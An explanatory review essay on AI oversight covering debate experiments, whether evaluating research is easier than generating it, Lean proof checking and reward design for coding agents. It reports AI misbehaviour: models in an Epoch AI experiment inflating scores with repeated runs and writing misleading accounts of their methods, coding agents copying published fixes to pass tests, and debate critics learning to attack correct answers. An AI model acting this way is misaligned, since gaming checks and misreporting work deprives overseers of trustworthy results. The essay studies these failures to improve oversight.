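Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A rebuttal from the proposer to the critic then raised accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with one critique. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured single verdicts rather than the effects of training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating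 up to 20 solutions and keeping the one most likely to win. On ten programming questions, selecting solutions for the judge's approval lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the best critiques as well made no measurable difference.

### A better proposer and a worse judge

Training can improve the proposer while the judge becomes less accurate. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics with a weaker Llama model as the judge. The proposer became more accurate than it did under consultancy, but less accurate than when it trained on the correct answers. In the four-turn version, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack every solution forcefully, even correct ones.

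A judge can become less accurate and still reward the proposer for being correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of proposals are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 80% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones, so 74% of its verdicts are right. Later, it accepts only 20% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, so only 42.5% of its verdicts are right. But a correct proposal is now four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, up from twice as likely, so the proposer still gains by being correct.

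Developers who want only a better proposer may accept this. But if a judge rejects most correct answers, they can't use its verdicts to decide which answers to trust. They also can't tell from the verdicts whether the critic's attacks have begun to succeed equally often against correct and incorrect proposals, at which point the proposer would no longer gain from being right.

Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, since the critic earned nothing for honesty and had the last word. They suggested penalising unfounded criticism or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but did not know whether such changes would work or lead to subtler problems. Their training curves came from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also noted that the model could solve most of the problems before training, which left less room for debate to help.

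### Errors that debaters can find

Human judges also have biases that debaters can exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to a common bias, such as a preference for longer answers or technical language. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

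Judgments moved towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four kinds of rewriting had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so unselected rhetoric may have a smaller average effect. However, training would also select for rhetoric that changes verdicts, and could repeat that selection many thousands of times.

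If both debaters learned the same tricks, the tricks might not give either side an unfair advantage, but the judge would still have to find the evidence among arguments designed to distract from it.

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examined how judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, a dishonest debater may be able to steer the dispute towards a claim that the judge gets wrong, as with the judge who believed that 91 was prime. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argued that a judge must therefore be reliable on the worst claims debaters can reach, not just on average. Experiments with assigned statements, including those by Carro and colleagues, cannot measure this risk because the debaters do not choose what to dispute.

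Voudouris and colleagues proposed juries of different kinds of judges, who would be less likely to make the same errors. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. When they grouped human judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not raise it further. In panels of seven AI judges drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It did not help panels made up of copies of one model, where judges in the minority often gave up correct answers to agree with the majority.

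Even a diverse jury may struggle as AI systems become more capable. Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games using chess-style Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games. When the overseen system had a 400-point advantage over its overseer, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. Success rates fell further as the advantage grew.

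Other gaps between judge and debater may matter more than the gap in problem-solving ability. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the logic puzzles, compared with 63% for the debater, yet it benefited from debate. The smaller gpt-oss model solved 59% of its problems, close to its debater's 68%, and did not benefit. A judge can be far worse at generation and still follow a critic's objection if the critic has found a real mistake and the judge is able and willing to check it.

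## Evaluating research papers

In 2018, Leike and colleagues chose research as one of their examples, even though there is no answer key for evaluating a new result. In their "academic researcher task", one agent runs a series of experiments and writes a paper about them. A second agent helps the user by checking that the experiments were done correctly, that the paper is clear, interesting and novel, and that it reports the results accurately. Leike and colleagues wrote that an excellent paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, whereas assessing a result is "often much easier" and peer reviewers do it routinely.

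Peer review shows that people evaluate papers in far less time than it takes to write them, but not how well they do it, and the 2018 paper gave no evidence on that. Some checks are also harder than others. Anyone in the field can tell from the text whether a paper is clear. Judging novelty requires knowing the earlier work, and judging whether the experiments were done correctly may require the code, the data and a record of every run.

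### From peer review to automated alignment research

Leike called the premise a "very general principle" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022) and argued that it probably applies to alignment research too. OpenAI planned to build an AI system that does alignment research, so that people could evaluate its work instead of doing the research themselves.

Leike's evidence included jobs, along with formal problems, sports and consumer products. Leike argued that a company can't spend as much time evaluating employees as the employees spend working. If such brief evaluation didn't work, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped performance reviews would outcompete the rest. This argument shows at most that managers judge better than chance, and Leike did not claim more. Managers can also watch an employee's work succeed or fail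 over months, while a reviewer usually sees a paper once.

Leike acknowledged exceptions such as encrypted images, and wondered whether code is still easier to review than to write when nobody may run it. To show the trouble deceptive inputs can cause, Leike noted that Go programs that play better than any human still lose to simple tricks. Leike thought measures of research quality could be useful for a while, but expected that if developers optimised too hard for any of them, it would eventually produce compelling but fundamentally flawed research.

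### What 77% agreement means

Leike's main evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2021, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, based on four reviews of three hours each. He considered the agreement rate incredibly high, given that writing took about 80 times as much work as reviewing.

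Two committees that decide at random will also agree on many papers, because both reject most of them. According to NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions that year. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers at random, both accept a given paper with probability 0.25² and both reject it with probability 0.75². They therefore agree

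0.0625 + 0.5625 = 62.5% of the time.

The actual committees agreed more often than chance by 14.5 percentage points, about 39% of the 37.5-point gap between chance and perfect agreement. The table shows the equivalent result for 400 papers when each committee accepts 100.

| | Committees deciding at random | Committees agreeing 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 25 | 54 |
| Only one accepts | 150 | 92 |
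| Both reject | 225 | 254 |

A second committee would reject 46 of every 100 papers that the first accepts. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) similarly concluded that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review process.

In its own report on the experiment, NeurIPS (2021) put the improvement over chance at 35%. This is slightly lower than 0.39 and implies that each committee accepted about 23% of the duplicated papers. A 2014 experiment gave a similar result. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, compared with 37.5% expected by chance.

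Leike also reported that committees agreed 94% of the time about which papers deserved an oral or "spotlight" presentation. But NeurIPS calculated that accepting only those papers would have been just 3% better than chance. Very few papers receive this distinction, so two committees agree about almost all the others by leaving them out. If each committee picked 3% of the papers at random, they would agree about 94% of the time.

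The comparison with OpenAI's own data has the same problem. Leike noted that people who rated AI outputs for the company agreed only 70% to 80% of the time. If they were choosing between two equally likely options, chance agreement would be 50%, and 75% would be halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which is better than the NeurIPS committees did.

The experiment still supports a modest version of Leike's claim. Twelve hours of reviewing gave the committees useful information about papers that took months to write. If the committees' errors were independent, combining several verdicts could reduce them. Nine committees would spend 108 hours on each paper, about a tenth of the time it took to write.

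### Agreement is not correctness

More committees would bring the verdict closer to reviewers' average opinion, which may be wrong. Two committees that reward polished writing could agree on most papers without checking any experiments.

Disagreement is more informative, because it sets a minimum error rate. If every paper has one correct decision, each disagreement means one of the two committees is wrong. The 92 disagreements in the table therefore imply at least 92 errors in 800 decisions, or 11.5%. The true rate could be higher, because both committees may have made the same mistake on some of the 308 papers they agreed on.

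NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a "fatal flaw". The conference reported that this rule let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been left out. It rejected four others for a fatal flaw even though one committee had recommended each, and in two more cases the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal. So a committee can approve a paper with a serious error, but most disagreements seem to have been about merit rather than a decisive mistake. The experiment could not count flaws that both committees missed.

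Review may also be better at filtering out bad papers than at choosing the best. NeurIPS warned that making the conference much more selective would make its choices significantly more arbitrary. A follow-up on the 2014 papers seven years later found that reviewers' quality scores for accepted papers did not correlate with the papers' citation counts. Citations don't measure correctness either, but this is a concern for anyone who wants to train an AI researcher on reviewers' scores, because training keeps pushing towards the highest-scoring work, where the scores may be least informative about quality.

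### The dispute over alignment research

Even if reviewers judge machine learning papers fairly well, they may be worse at judging alignment research. Researchers argued about this in 2022 in the comments on an earlier post by Leike. Wentworth objected that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects those that fool the reviewer.

Christiano replied that how serious this problem is depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, good ideas are much easier to recognise than to produce, even when nobody has stated them formally. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgments, so evaluation is not much easier than generation. Christiano placed alignment research somewhere in the middle and thought that its branches differed widely.

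Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy in fields that already have robust definitions of what they study, which alignment research lacks. Christiano responded that people also find it easier to recognise a good definition than to invent one. They were partly arguing about different claims, since Wentworth was asking whether evaluation is reliable and Christiano was defending the claim that it is easier than generation.

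Another commenter put the objection in numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that picks a good-looking document at random then has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of picking one that works. Christiano pointed out that the same count applies to proposals by people, who do not write by picking persuasive documents at random, so the chance of success depends on how the system arrives at its proposals. Christiano agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but expected good work to become the easier way to pass a long review with well-informed critics, depending on the kind of work.

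In the same discussion, Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people can avoid accepting any bad proposal, even if they reject some good ones. Rejecting good proposals matters less because the system can generate more, for example twice as many if reviewers reject half the good ones, but generating more doesn't undo the acceptance of a bad proposal. Leike thought the strong claim was probably false. He was more optimistic about the weak claim, that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can generate them with the same assistance.

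In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike also argued that if people can't evaluate alignment research, this would hinder research done by humans too. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find a solution independently.

This is a good argument against giving up on evaluation, but it doesn't show that evaluation works. One commenter thought the greater danger was that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. Another reply was that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking safe when they are not. Readers of human research rely partly on the author's good faith, but they can't assume an AI system's good faith when they are trying to establish whether it is trustworthy.

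The 12 hours in Leike's estimate also exclude the years reviewers spent in training. A commenter made a similar point about AES, a widely used encryption standard, and roughly guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that researchers had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, for example by discovering the attacks it has to withstand. Leaving out training is reasonable in an established field, where the same training serves for thousands of papers. In a field where researchers are still working out what a good answer looks like, most of the effort of evaluation may go into finding that out.

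*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and suggests using that research to help automate the more conceptual kind safely. In a comment on the essay, its author said that human evaluation has a better record in sciences such as physics and biology than in philosophy or predicting the future.

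### Two AI-written papers and their expert reviewers

Until recently, the academic researcher task was hypothetical. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried something close to it. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as if for a conference.

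Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and proposed sensible hypotheses, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few unsuccessful ways of detecting when a model's data has changed and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

The reviewers were confident in their verdicts, but Kirgis and colleagues wrote that the evaluation required days of work from experts on the exact question, which is why they could study only two papers. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget, so the reviewers' time may have cost more than running the model. The reviewers were also unusually well qualified because they had already done the generation, by spending months answering the same question.

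Their position also has drawbacks, since they knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the papers' faults were not subtle, and a second test with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar faults.

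Ordinary peer review would have been cheaper but easier to pass by luck, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. For example, the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, had one of three papers pass review for a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. Three average submissions would have had about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, if the decisions were independent.

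The agents also had AI reviewers, much like the assistant in the 2018 example. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the experts' objections, including the hand-picked data, but listed them alongside minor complaints as if all were equally important. It also mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

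Kirgis and colleagues took the AI reviews as a sign that evaluating research is easier than generating it for these systems, and noted that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through training. They cautioned that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Measuring the reviewers' accuracy would also require testing them on good papers.

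The correct criticisms did not lead to better research. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a new approach. Reinforcement learning might make better use of the same reviews, since it can reward a different approach if an agent tries one. But if every attempt has the same fundamental weakness, the reviewer can only choose among bad papers.

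### When the write-up hides the problem

Reading a paper carefully may not be enough to evaluate it if it leaves out how the researcher obtained the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that shows why. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this method.

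This task has a numerical score, so it should be easier to evaluate than an open-ended paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But the method greatly slowed training, and after adjusting for that and excluding improvements outside the rules of the task, the researchers estimated the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed that it did.

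Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Suppose a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average, and a reader who sees only that run may mistake luck for progress. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol did not mention its own. The researchers could see from the transcripts that both models had recognised that the repetition would inflate their scores.

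The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely mentioned the existing work the methods relied on. Owen and Bye noted that these accounts were not directly untrue. A peer reviewer could therefore have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. People had to check each result, which Owen and Bye believe undercuts the value of using AI for research.

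Assumption 2 is about evaluating outcomes. In research, the outcome that matters is whether the method works, and the paper is only a report of it. A reviewer who scores the report rewards whatever makes a method look effective, including a lucky run. To evaluate the method itself, someone has to inspect the logs or repeat the experiments, which can take far longer than 12 hours of reading. Neither 2026 study compared how long evaluation and generation took, so they do not show that evaluation was harder.

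Both experiments used models from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' AI R&D abilities are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators in both experiments could compare the AI system's work with a human answer to the same question, but developers who want AI systems to solve open problems in alignment will have no such answer.

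## Checking code and mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs and computer programs look easier to evaluate than research papers because software can check a proof step by step and run a program against tests. Both checks are forms of verification, meaning evaluation against a fixed definition of correctness. A proof checker applies a complete definition of a valid proof, but a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of.

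### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason to use Lean. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked and that new proofs can build on.

Lean turns a proof into many elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* put the kernel at roughly a couple of thousand lines of code. Users need to trust only those lines, even if the AI system that wrote the proof is full of bugs, because the kernel rejects any invalid step however persuasive it looks. In the 2018 debate paper's example of a proof thousands of pages long, an opponent had to find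 the mistake before the judge could see it. Lean doesn't need an opponent to do this because the kernel checks every step.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

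The proof is 17 million lines long. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 23,600 hours to read it, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
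3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checking was fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Using several checkers guards against mistakes in any one of them. The mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) points out that Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

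This case strongly supports the premise, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years and computers checked the proof in minutes. But the checkers established only that the proof is correct. Mathematicians still have to work out and explain its new ideas, and no checker can score how well they do that.

### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, which in Lean includes zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

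A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the statement excluded zero but also accidentally required c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, so the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, but other theorems require far more reading.

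| Theorem | What a person has to check |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Two lines that use Mathlib's vetted definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines in addition to Mathlib |

The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification, but the blog post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most complicated groups. The post calls the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against errors that would make the statement false, since a false statement could not be proved, but it is weaker evidence against errors that would make the statement too easy to prove.

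Readers can also be wrong about which result the computer has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, and about 45% came with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, and a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

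But Lean code did not guarantee that a manuscript's main result was correct. Xena reports that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems (13%) does not state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. In November, nobody had systematically compared the formal and informal statements for many of the manuscripts, though the blog post gave no reason to expect failures.

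OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December raises the same issue. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying manuscripts make broader claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

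Even a correct proof of a correctly written statement can be wrongly labeled as the solution to an open problem. In a discussion recorded in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a member of the Lean community points out that one supposed solution was only a proof of a trivial bound already in the literature. Somebody had mistakenly tagged the bound as open.

### Why passing tests is weaker than being correct

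Tests check a program on particular inputs. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and its tests cover 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024. It passes all four but gets 2100 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. An attempt to prove that the program follows the calendar's rules would fail, because the proof would have to cover every year.

Tests can also reject correct programs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's AI researchers build training tasks from repairs that developers made to public software. The original program must fail the tests, and the developers' repair must pass them. This shows that the tests reject one wrong program and accept one correct one, but a different correct repair may still fail. The researchers found tests that required a typing error in the output, and others that checked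 something unrelated to the task. Some task descriptions referred to private discussions that the AI system could not see.

### Four ways to reward a coding agent

The Qwen team argues that the old intuition about verification "is being inverted" for coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software by themselves. Agents can now easily produce complicated programs, and it has become harder to check them reliably than to produce them. The team wants a reward that is scalable enough for training, faithful to what the user wants and hard to exploit. Most existing methods have only two of these qualities. Tests are scalable and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what users want. AI judges are scalable and faithful but easier to fool, and human experts are too slow.

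The team tried a different reward for each of four kinds of task:

| Task | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Tests, with a monitor that penalises shortcuts | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Building web pages | An AI judge that operates the page in a browser | Score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday programming | Approval or rejection in users' replies | Score on an internal benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1% |
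| Writing whole projects | An AI evaluator that inspects and tests the project | Training on selected projects scored 23.5, against 21.6 for a random selection of the same size |

In the first experiment, some agents passed the tests by finding the published fix online instead of working it out. The monitor looked for such behaviour in the record of each agent's actions. On average across three benchmarks, training with the monitor reduced the share of tasks passed with a detected shortcut from 28.57% to 0.56%. The total pass rate, counting passes with and without shortcuts, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. However, the same kind of monitor was used both to train and to score the model, so any shortcuts it could not detect would count as honest passes.

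In the web page experiment, when the AI judge saw only code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer code. A judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms avoided this problem.

User feedback comes from the people whose wishes matter, but most of it is hard to interpret. After the opening request, 76.6% of users' messages were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive. A user who moves on to the next request may be satisfied or may have missed a bug.

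The team concluded that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier too. Its clearest evidence comes from the software repairs, where the pass rate could stay high late in training without the monitor while honest performance fell sharply. In the monitored training, an AI reviewer regularly searched for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list.

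These results show that several fixed rewards failed, but they do not establish that all fixed rewards must fail. Lean's kernel, for example, is a fixed verifier that a more capable model cannot exploit unless the kernel has a bug. The team also did not compare the effort of writing programs with the effort of checking them, so its evidence for an inversion shows only that verification limits training, and leaves open whether checking takes more work than writing. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly describes verification, rather than raw capability, as often the main obstacle in training agents.

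### Code that may not be run

In 2022, Leike asked whether code is still easier to review than to write if nobody may run it. The question matters because running an untrusted program can be dangerous. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code, the author first put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because such code could in theory delete files. A sandbox helps only if the program cannot escape from it and does not behave differently inside it.

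A reviewer who cannot run a program has to predict its behaviour from the text. The Qwen team's evaluator for whole projects often judged programs without running them, and approved incorrect ones that looked plausible. Even after the team told it to run tests, it mostly tested individual functions and missed projects that did not work as a whole. Instructions to test the complete program raised how often it picked the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 63.9%. The best project was the one that passed the most of its original tests, which is only an approximate measure of quality.

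Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured how well language models judge short programs by reading them. Four Qwen models had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. A judge that approved every program would have scored 0.78, because 1,560 of the 2,464 programs were correct, and two of the four models scored lower than that. Stronger models did better, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.96 on a smaller set when it could reason first. The programs were single functions with ordinary mistakes, which are much easier to judge than a large program designed to hide a flaw.

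Reviewers can use a formal proof to evaluate a program without running it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic software into Lean, where AI systems proved it correct and Lean's kernel checked the proofs. With such a proof, the answer to Leike's question can be yes even for code that is hard to read, but somebody first has to define what "correct" means for that program.

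### Writing the specification

Verification is easy once a correct standard exists, but writing the standard is itself a generation task, and the standard can contain errors that no checker will detect. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

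People can state exactly what sorting and cryptography programs should do. Klaus and colleagues took their definitions of correctness from existing libraries of formal specifications. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to prove security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for access rules, and then tests the real software against the model. Wentworth objected in 2024 that describing a program formally can take as much work as writing it. This objection is stronger for software with a vaguer purpose. The Qwen team adds that people often can't state all their expectations until they see a program that violates one.

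Developers might ask an AI system to write the standard, but a model that is good at applying a specification can be poor at writing one. Chen, Chen and colleagues gave the four Qwen models short descriptions of programs and asked them to write tests. The tests rejected 94% to 98% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. In a closer study of one model, 70% of the test suites ran properly but rejected a known correct program, because the model had gotten the expected answers wrong. Some tests required error messages that were not in the description.

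In another experiment, the models saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". They did poorly at listing the words that fit, and better at judging one word at a time. When three of the models instead wrote the rule as a short program, the program was almost always right, so the difficulty was not in stating a rule they already had. A software description, by contrast, leaves the model to work out what should happen in each case.

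These experiments mostly used models that answered in one pass. Letting models reason first nearly closed the gap on the word lists. It also raised the F1 score of the tests Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from 0.65 to 0.86, but did not improve GPT-5.1's tests.

Reviewers can also find it hard to spot mistakes in a standard. When the researchers planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Missing answers are harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of them independently instead of checking what is already listed.

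The most effective remedy was to run a correct program and replace the tests' wrong expected answers with its output. For one model, this raised the share of usable test suites from 21% to 69%, and the suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The model had therefore chosen good test cases but predicted their results badly. Outside a benchmark, however, a correct program may be what the user is trying to get. If the only way to produce reliable tests is to write the program first, the tests do not make evaluation easier than generation.

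### Checking facts from memory

A reference work may already contain the correct answer to a factual question, but a model that answers from memory has only what it learned in training. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual questions from computational problems, such as those in NP, and from aesthetic tasks, which have no objective measure of quality.

Eight models trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.

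Existing models showed a similar gap. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%. Guessing would get 50% when judging a proposed score and almost 0% when recalling one. If the judging result is rescaled so that guessing counts as 0% and perfect judgment as 100%, the 84% becomes 68%, which is still higher than the model's recall rate of about 50%.

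The models recognized correct answers less reliably when a fact changed. After the researchers trained them on a new answer, the models gave that answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one when checking. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. Existing models made a similar mistake with weekly music charts, rejecting random top-ten songs more often than songs that had held the same position a week earlier or later. A developer who updates a model this way can therefore correct its own answers while it still accepts outdated ones when judging other systems.
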